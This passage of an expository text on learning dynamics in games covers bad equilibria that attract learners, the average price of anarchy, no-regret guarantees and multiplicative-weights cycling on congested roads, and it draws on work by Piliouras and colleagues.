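The outcome also depends on each user in the bad equilibrium being exactly indifferent between staying away and returning home alone. Suppose staying home has an extra fixed cost $k$ for each user. A user who returned alone would then lose $k$, so the bad equilibrium attracts users who start close enough to it. If all three start with the same probability of staying home, they end up away whenever that probability is below $k/4$.

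| Extra cost of staying home | Price of anarchy | All end up away if they start at home less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | never |
| 0.1 | 2.38 | 2.5% of the time |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 12.5% of the time |
| 1 | 1.67 | 25% of the time |

Piliouras and colleagues note that a slight change of this kind gives the bad equilibrium only a negligible basin of attraction. That is right for the first rows. But a price of anarchy of 2 is still a large loss, and learning agents can now reach the equilibrium that causes it.

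### Learners also leave mixed equilibria

An earlier paper, *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games* (Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos, 2009), explored the idea that learning avoids some equilibria. It studied agents who use multiplicative weights. Each agent keeps a weight for every strategy and, after each round, reduces the weights of worse-performing strategies more. In almost all congestion games with a finite number of agents, this leads to a pure equilibrium. Replicator dynamics are the same rule with infinitely small steps.

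Kleinberg and colleagues also found a condition that every stable outcome must meet. If two agents are both mixing and one is fixed on a single strategy from its mix, the other must still be indifferent between the strategies in its own mix. The fully mixed equilibrium of the protocol game fails this condition, because an agent whose partner always plays A strictly prefers A.

Piliouras and colleagues prove more generally that every mixed equilibrium of a potential game is a strict saddle, unless the potential is completely flat to second order there. An agent's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so the potential can curve only when two or more agents change their probabilities together. If it curves upward in one direction, it must therefore curve downward in another.

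In the protocol game, the potential is the payoff that both agents receive. If both agents move 0.01 of probability from C to A at the fully mixed equilibrium, the payoff rises by 0.0006, and it falls by the same amount if one agent makes that move and the other makes the opposite one. Agents that follow rising payoffs therefore drift towards a common protocol and away from the worst equilibrium.

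### Harmful equilibria that attract learners

In the protocol game, the objection rules out the fully mixed equilibrium and its ratio of 7.7, but not C, which attracts agents who start close enough to it. The price of anarchy over the equilibria that attract learners is therefore still 5.

Piliouras and colleagues accept that a pure equilibrium attracts nearby learners if every agent would strictly lose by switching. Their theorem about bad pure equilibria covers particular games that make a bound tight. They expect the same of tight examples with other cost functions but don't prove it. The old example of users who share an expensive link has the same weakness as the three homes, because a user who moved alone to the cheap link would pay the same as before. Many harmful equilibria have no such tie. For example, the worse equilibrium in the Stag Hunt attracts about 74% of starting points.

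One of their own examples also has a bad equilibrium that attracts learners. Two users each have two options, and the game has two pure equilibria, one costing each user 1 and the other 2. Learners reach the second from about 26% of starting points.

### Averaging over starting points

One response to the objection is the average price of anarchy, which weights each equilibrium by how often learning leads to it. It applies to any learning rule that always converges to a single point. Panageas and Piliouras prove that replicator dynamics do so in linear congestion games and in networks of coordination games.

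The average price of anarchy can be far below the ordinary one. When $n$ agents choose among $n$ identical links, the ordinary price of anarchy, measured by the load on the busiest link, grows without limit as $n$ increases, but the average is exactly 1. With unequal links whose delays rise linearly, the average is at most 3/2 and equals 1 for almost every choice of delays. In a star network, where one central agent has to coordinate with any number of neighbours, the average is at most 1.42, although the ordinary price of anarchy has no limit.

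Panageas and Piliouras can sometimes find the basins without running simulations, because a certain quantity stays constant along each learning path. In the Stag Hunt, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the hunters' probabilities of choosing stag, this quantity is the ratio of $p_1^2(1-p_1)$ to $p_2^2(1-p_2)$. The border between the two basins is the curve where the ratio is 1 and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are on opposite sides of their mixed-equilibrium value. The 74% is the area on one side of this curve.

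The average depends on which starting points are likely. A uniform distribution represents knowing nothing about the agents. But if a supplier has already shipped thousands of devices that use protocol C, new devices will learn among users of C, and the 7% share of uniformly drawn starting points that lead to C is a poor estimate of the new devices' chance of adopting it.

The average price of anarchy is also a ratio, so it too depends on where zero sits on the cost scale. In the two-user game above, the average cost is 1.26 times the optimum. Subtracting 0.99 from every cost leaves the learning paths unchanged, but the cost per user falls to 0.01 in the better equilibrium and 1.01 in the worse one, and the average rises to about 27 times the optimum. The average loss measured as a difference from the optimum stays at 0.26 per user. Piliouras and colleagues use this kind of shift to prove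 that the average price of anarchy has no upper limit either, even when every cost stays positive and rises with use.

### What a no-regret guarantee allows

Many results about learning assume only that each agent, whatever learning rule it uses, has no regret in the long run. This means that its average payoff ends up at least about as high as any single fixed strategy would have earned against the others' actual play. The empirical distribution of the agents' joint play then approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

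*Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games* (Monnot and Piliouras, 2017) proves the converse, that for every coarse correlated equilibrium, some set of no-regret learners reaches it. The agents follow a shared script in which each action profile appears as often as the equilibrium prescribes. If any agent deviates, the others switch permanently to an ordinary no-regret algorithm.

In the protocol game, a script of 529 rounds could reproduce the fully mixed equilibrium exactly, because the equilibrium's probabilities are multiples of 1/529. Each agent would average 15/23, and no fixed protocol would have earned more. So the no-regret property alone doesn't rule out the worst equilibrium, although typical learning rules leave it. *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games* (2016) similarly distinguishes multiplicative weights, which select among equilibria, from no-regret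 play in general and from agents who take turns switching to their best response, both of which could converge to the worst equilibrium.

Monnot and Piliouras measure what such learners can gain or lose compared with Nash equilibria. For a game with costs,

$$\text{value of learning} = \frac{\text{cost of best Nash}}{\text{cost of best coarse correlated}}, \qquad \text{price of learning} = \frac{\text{cost of worst coarse correlated}}{\text{cost of worst Nash}}.$$

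Both ratios are inverted when agents maximize payoffs instead of minimizing costs. In Chicken, the best Nash equilibrium has a total payoff of 9.33 and the worst has 9, while coarse correlated equilibria range from 7.2 to 10.5. The value of learning is therefore 10.5/9.33, or about 1.13, and the price of learning is 9/7.2, or 1.25. In games with two agents, two strategies each and nonnegative costs, the price of learning can be as high as 2. The value of learning can come arbitrarily close to 3/2, and Monnot and Piliouras believe it can't go higher. If one agent has a third strategy, both ratios can be arbitrarily large.

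Such extremes are rare in random games. Monnot and Piliouras generated a million games with two strategies per agent and a million with three. In many of them both ratios were 1, and the number of games fell rapidly as the ratios rose. Some games had a high value of learning and some had a high price of learning, but none had both.

In congestion games, the difference between the two kinds of equilibrium also shrinks as each agent's share of the traffic gets smaller. Coarse correlated equilibria then put almost all their probability close to the single equilibrium flow. This suggests that a large population of learning drivers should do no worse than the equilibrium, but only if they actually have no regret.

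### Learning that does worse than any equilibrium

Piliouras and colleagues study a large population choosing between two identical roads, where the delay is the $p$-th power of the traffic. The only equilibrium flow is an even split, which is also optimal, so the price of anarchy is 1. Let $x_t$ be the share of drivers on the first road on day $t$. With multiplicative weights, the next day's share is

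$$x_{t+1} = \frac{x_t}{x_t + (1-x_t)\,\exp\!\big(a\,[x_t^p - (1-x_t)^p]\big)},$$

where $a$ measures how strongly drivers react to the day's delays. If $a$ is above $2^{p+1}/p$, they overreact. Too many leave the slower road, which makes the other one slower the next day, and almost every starting point leads to a cycle in which the shares swap daily between $\sigma$ and $1-\sigma$. The cost relative to the optimum is then

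$$2^p\big[\sigma^{p+1} + (1-\sigma)^{p+1}\big],$$

which approaches $2^p$ as $a$ grows.

For example, if $p = 4$ and $a = 10$, about 99.2% of drivers use the same road each day and nearly all of them switch the next. The total delay is about 15.4 times the optimum. The price of anarchy grows only in proportion to $p/\ln p$, even on the worst network.

| Power $p$ | Even split is unstable if $a$ is above | Highest price of anarchy on any network | Limit of the cost from learning |
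|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.63 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.15 | 16 |
| 10 | 205 | 3.51 | 1,024 |

This doesn't contradict the guarantees for no-regret learners, because these drivers have a lot of regret. In the example, a driver who always took the same road would meet heavy traffic only every other day and roughly halve their delay. But an observer who looked only at averages would see half the traffic on each road and equal average delays, as at the equilibrium.

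The guarantees require small learning steps, and more traffic requires smaller ones. The reaction strength $a$ is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the $p$-th power of the population, so with $p = 4$, doubling the population makes $a$ about 16 times as large at the same learning rate. Drivers could avoid the cycle by scaling their learning rate to the largest possible delay, but Piliouras and colleagues object that individual drivers don't know that delay and would learn extremely slowly if they used it. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) also links chaotic learning in potential games to large learning rates.

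Small changes to the learning rule can also affect whether agents reach an equilibrium at all. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (2017) compares two versions of the rule that are nearly the same when the learning rate $\varepsilon$ is small. The version that multiplies a strategy's weight by $1 - \varepsilon \times \text{cost}$ converges to an equilibrium, but the version that multiplies it by $(1-\varepsilon)^{\text{cost}}$ can cycle or become chaotic.

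Agents can also waste effort on a pointless expense without having any regret. In another example from Piliouras and colleagues, two agents choose between two roads, each of which costs its users 1 when one agent is on it and 2 when both are. Either agent can also pay a pointless fee of, say, 0.4. The agents follow a script in which they take different roads, swap every round and always pay the fee, so each has a total cost of 1.4 per round. Staying on one road without paying the fee would cost an agent 1.5 on average, because the other agent would be there half the time. Neither agent therefore has any regret, although both could save 0.4 every round by not paying the fee.

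The total of 2.8 is higher than the total of 2 at either pure equilibrium but lower than the 3 at the mixed one, so it is consistent with price-of-anarchy bounds that cover coarse correlated equilibria. The agents in this example also need a script written in advance, whereas the two-road cycle requires only a common learning rule and a high learning rate.

Learning can beat equilibrium too. Panageas and Piliouras cite games in which replicator dynamics cycle and do better than even the best Nash equilibrium.

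### What should the search look for instead?

To address the objection, an analyst could search only for equilibria that attract learners, average over starting points, or search over the learning process. These three approaches give different answers in the games above. The figures below use replicator dynamics for the first two games and multiplicative weights for the third.

| What the analyst reports | Protocol game | Three homes | Two roads, $p=4$, $a=10$ |
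|---|---|---|---|
| Worst Nash equilibrium | 7.7 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Worst equilibrium that attracts learners | 5 | 1 | none exists |
| Average over starting points | 1.24 | 1 | undefined |
| Worst long-run result of learning | 5 | 1 | 15.4 |

The smallest change is to restrict the search to attracting equilibria. For a pure equilibrium, the analyst can check how much each agent would lose by switching alone. The smallest such loss is 1 when both agents play C and zero when all three users are away from home. The restricted search misses cycles, as well as unstable equilibria that agents leave slowly. It would also discard the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, which is mixed and doesn't attract replicator dynamics. A positive loss also doesn't guarantee stability for every kind of agent. In the naming experiments with language models, some groups abandoned a word that everyone was using,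 even though each agent would have lost points by switching alone.

Averaging over starting points describes typical performance, so it hides rare but very bad outcomes. A version of C with a very low payoff would barely change the average, because so few starting points lead there. The average is also undefined when learning doesn't settle, a case Panageas and Piliouras leave as an open problem. Piliouras and colleagues suggest studying every long-run pattern of behaviour that a positive share of starting points leads to, including cycles and chaos.

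A search over learning would simulate the agents as they learn, varying their starting points, learning rules and learning rates to find the highest average loss. It could find C without relying on a lucky random start, and it is the only one of these approaches that finds the two-road cycle. But it shows only how the tested learners behave. With $p = 4$, an analyst who started from a nearly even split and tried only values of $a$ below 8 would see the drivers converge to the optimum. The same formula leads to a cycle when $a = 7$ and the drivers start from an 80/20 split, so the analyst has to vary the starting points and learning rates together.

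Some runs are also hard to reproduce. Piliouras and colleagues describe a game with six agents in which the average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium while play stays chaotic, as long as two groups of three start identical. When they changed the starting strategies by about one part in 100,000, the agents ended up in different cycles depending on the exact change. A search over learning would therefore need many runs from almost the same starting point, and even then it would not give an upper limit on the loss from untested learners.
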